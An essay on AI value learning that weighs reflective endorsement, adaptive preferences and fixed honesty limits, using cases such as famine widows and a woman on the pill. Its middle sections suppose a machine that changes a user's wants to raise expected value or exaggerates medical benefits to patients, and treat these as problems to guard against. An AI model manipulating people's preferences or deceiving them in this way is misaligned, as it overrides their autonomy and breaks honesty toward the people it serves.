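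A man who knows all about caffeine and is glad to depend on it is a willing addict. He endorses his desire, and most people would want a machine to make him coffee. Anorexia is a much harder case, because a woman who is starving herself may say after long reflection that she wants to be thin more than she wants to live. A reverse engineer can see that her hunger is not serving its function, and Foot can say that she is not flourishing as a human being, but a learner that relies on endorsement would apparently have to help her diet. A defender of such a learner could reply that starvation affects how people think, so her reflection is unreliable, and that some patients who recover are glad of treatment they resisted. This is a good reply, but recovery also changes what she wants. If we appeal to what she will endorse afterwards, we need some way to distinguish curing a person from replacing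 her aims.

### Preferences shaped by hardship

Endorsement can also mislead when people have little to hope for. The economist Amartya Sen described a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did. The widows were very unlikely to have been healthier. Sen thought they had grown used to expecting little. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences", which has nothing to do with natural selection, for wants that have shrunk to fit what is available. A machine that asked the widows what they needed might have concluded that they were fine.

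One remedy, which sometimes works, is to serve the preferences people would have if they knew more. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who did not protest about their lack of clean water until a government programme taught them about their situation. They then demanded water, electricity and a health visitor. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an oppressive or addictive environment can change what someone wants without changing what she knows. Her new preferences are then no better or worse informed than her old ones, so this remedy gives no basis for choosing between them.

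The design stance would alert the machine to the widows' malnutrition, since malnutrition damages a body whether or not its owner complains. But selection may also have favoured the tendency to stop wanting what we can't get, because an animal that keeps struggling for it wastes energy. In that case the widows' resignation was an evolved function working properly. Foot's approach is more helpful. Nussbaum, who also draws on Aristotle, lists things that every human being should be able to have or do, including being well nourished and planning one's own life. Her list explains what was wrong in Calcutta even if no widow complained.

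A learner can use such a list without letting it override anyone. If a woman wants much less than people generally need, the machine has a reason to ask more questions, explain what is possible, offer her better options, and see whether she still wants so little. It should apply the same test to the woman on the pill. She may want no child at present only because she can't afford a bigger flat. A helpful machine would then tell her about cheaper housing, and she might change her mind. That wouldn't mean her present aim isn't really hers. Everybody's plans depend on what they can afford, and she has good reasons for not wanting a baby in a flat that small.

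### Changing people to suit the machine

A machine that can influence what people want could make its job easier by changing their wants. Suppose finishing her degree is worth 10 units to the woman, and the machine can give her a 60% chance of success, for an expected value of 6. It could instead persuade her to want a short certificate course. The certificate would then be worth 8 units to her, and she would have a 95% chance of getting it, for an expected value of 7.6. If the machine's task is to satisfy whatever she wants at the time, it should change her mind.

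We could tell the machine to go by the aims she has now. If the certificate is worth only 3 units to her, persuading her has an expected value of 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, and the machine will leave her alone. But a machine that kept serving the aims she had at twenty-five would be no help at thirty-five, when she wanted to adopt a child. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticizes the usual ways of training chatbots for relying on a fixed snapshot of people's preferences while people and their world change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that we would have to separate legitimate changes in a person's values from illegitimate ones, and admit that it is not obvious how.

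A machine that served evolved functions would have nothing to gain by manipulating the woman's opinions, because persuasion cannot change what selection favoured in her ancestors. But she also could not change the machine's target, however good her reasons were. Most people would rather risk some manipulation than have a machine pursue a purpose for them that they could never revise.

The risk is smaller if the machine has to be open about what it is doing. The woman might happily let it show her the drop-out rates for her degree. She would object if it hid the encouraging figures, and hiding them would work only if she didn't know. So a fair test of a change in her aims is whether she would accept how it came about if she knew everything the machine had done. A thorough manipulator might get her to approve afterwards, which is a reason to ask her beforehand as well.

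Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that openness and agreement are not enough. In their view, even clear and widely shared preferences can wreck a society, partly because evolution and culture shaped human values for survival and tribal cohesion rather than for large modern states. About 30% of adults worldwide, for example, think a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly. People with harmful values may write them into the standards they negotiate for AI. Kazeev and Phan therefore want AI to aim for competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to adapt to people's differing values only within those limits.

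Kazeev and Phan's worry about negotiation is fair, but their alternative is closer to reflective endorsement than it sounds. They defend the limits as what people hope for from AI when they think about it, rather than what they reward in the moment. People say they want honesty, for instance, but give higher ratings to a chatbot that flatters them. If most people decided on reflection that they preferred flattery, Kazeev and Phan would need another defence of the limits.

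Kazeev and Phan's treatment of honesty is the part most useful to a value learner that chooses actions by their results. Such a machine might discover that patients take their medicine more reliably if it exaggerates the benefits. Kazeev and Phan rule out the lie from the start, without weighing the good it would do against the harm, and allow the machine only an honest doctor's freedom to choose what to emphasise and when. This would protect the woman on the pill even if the machine wrongly concluded that she really wanted more descendants. It could tell her so and give its reasons, but it could not swap her pills for sugar pills.
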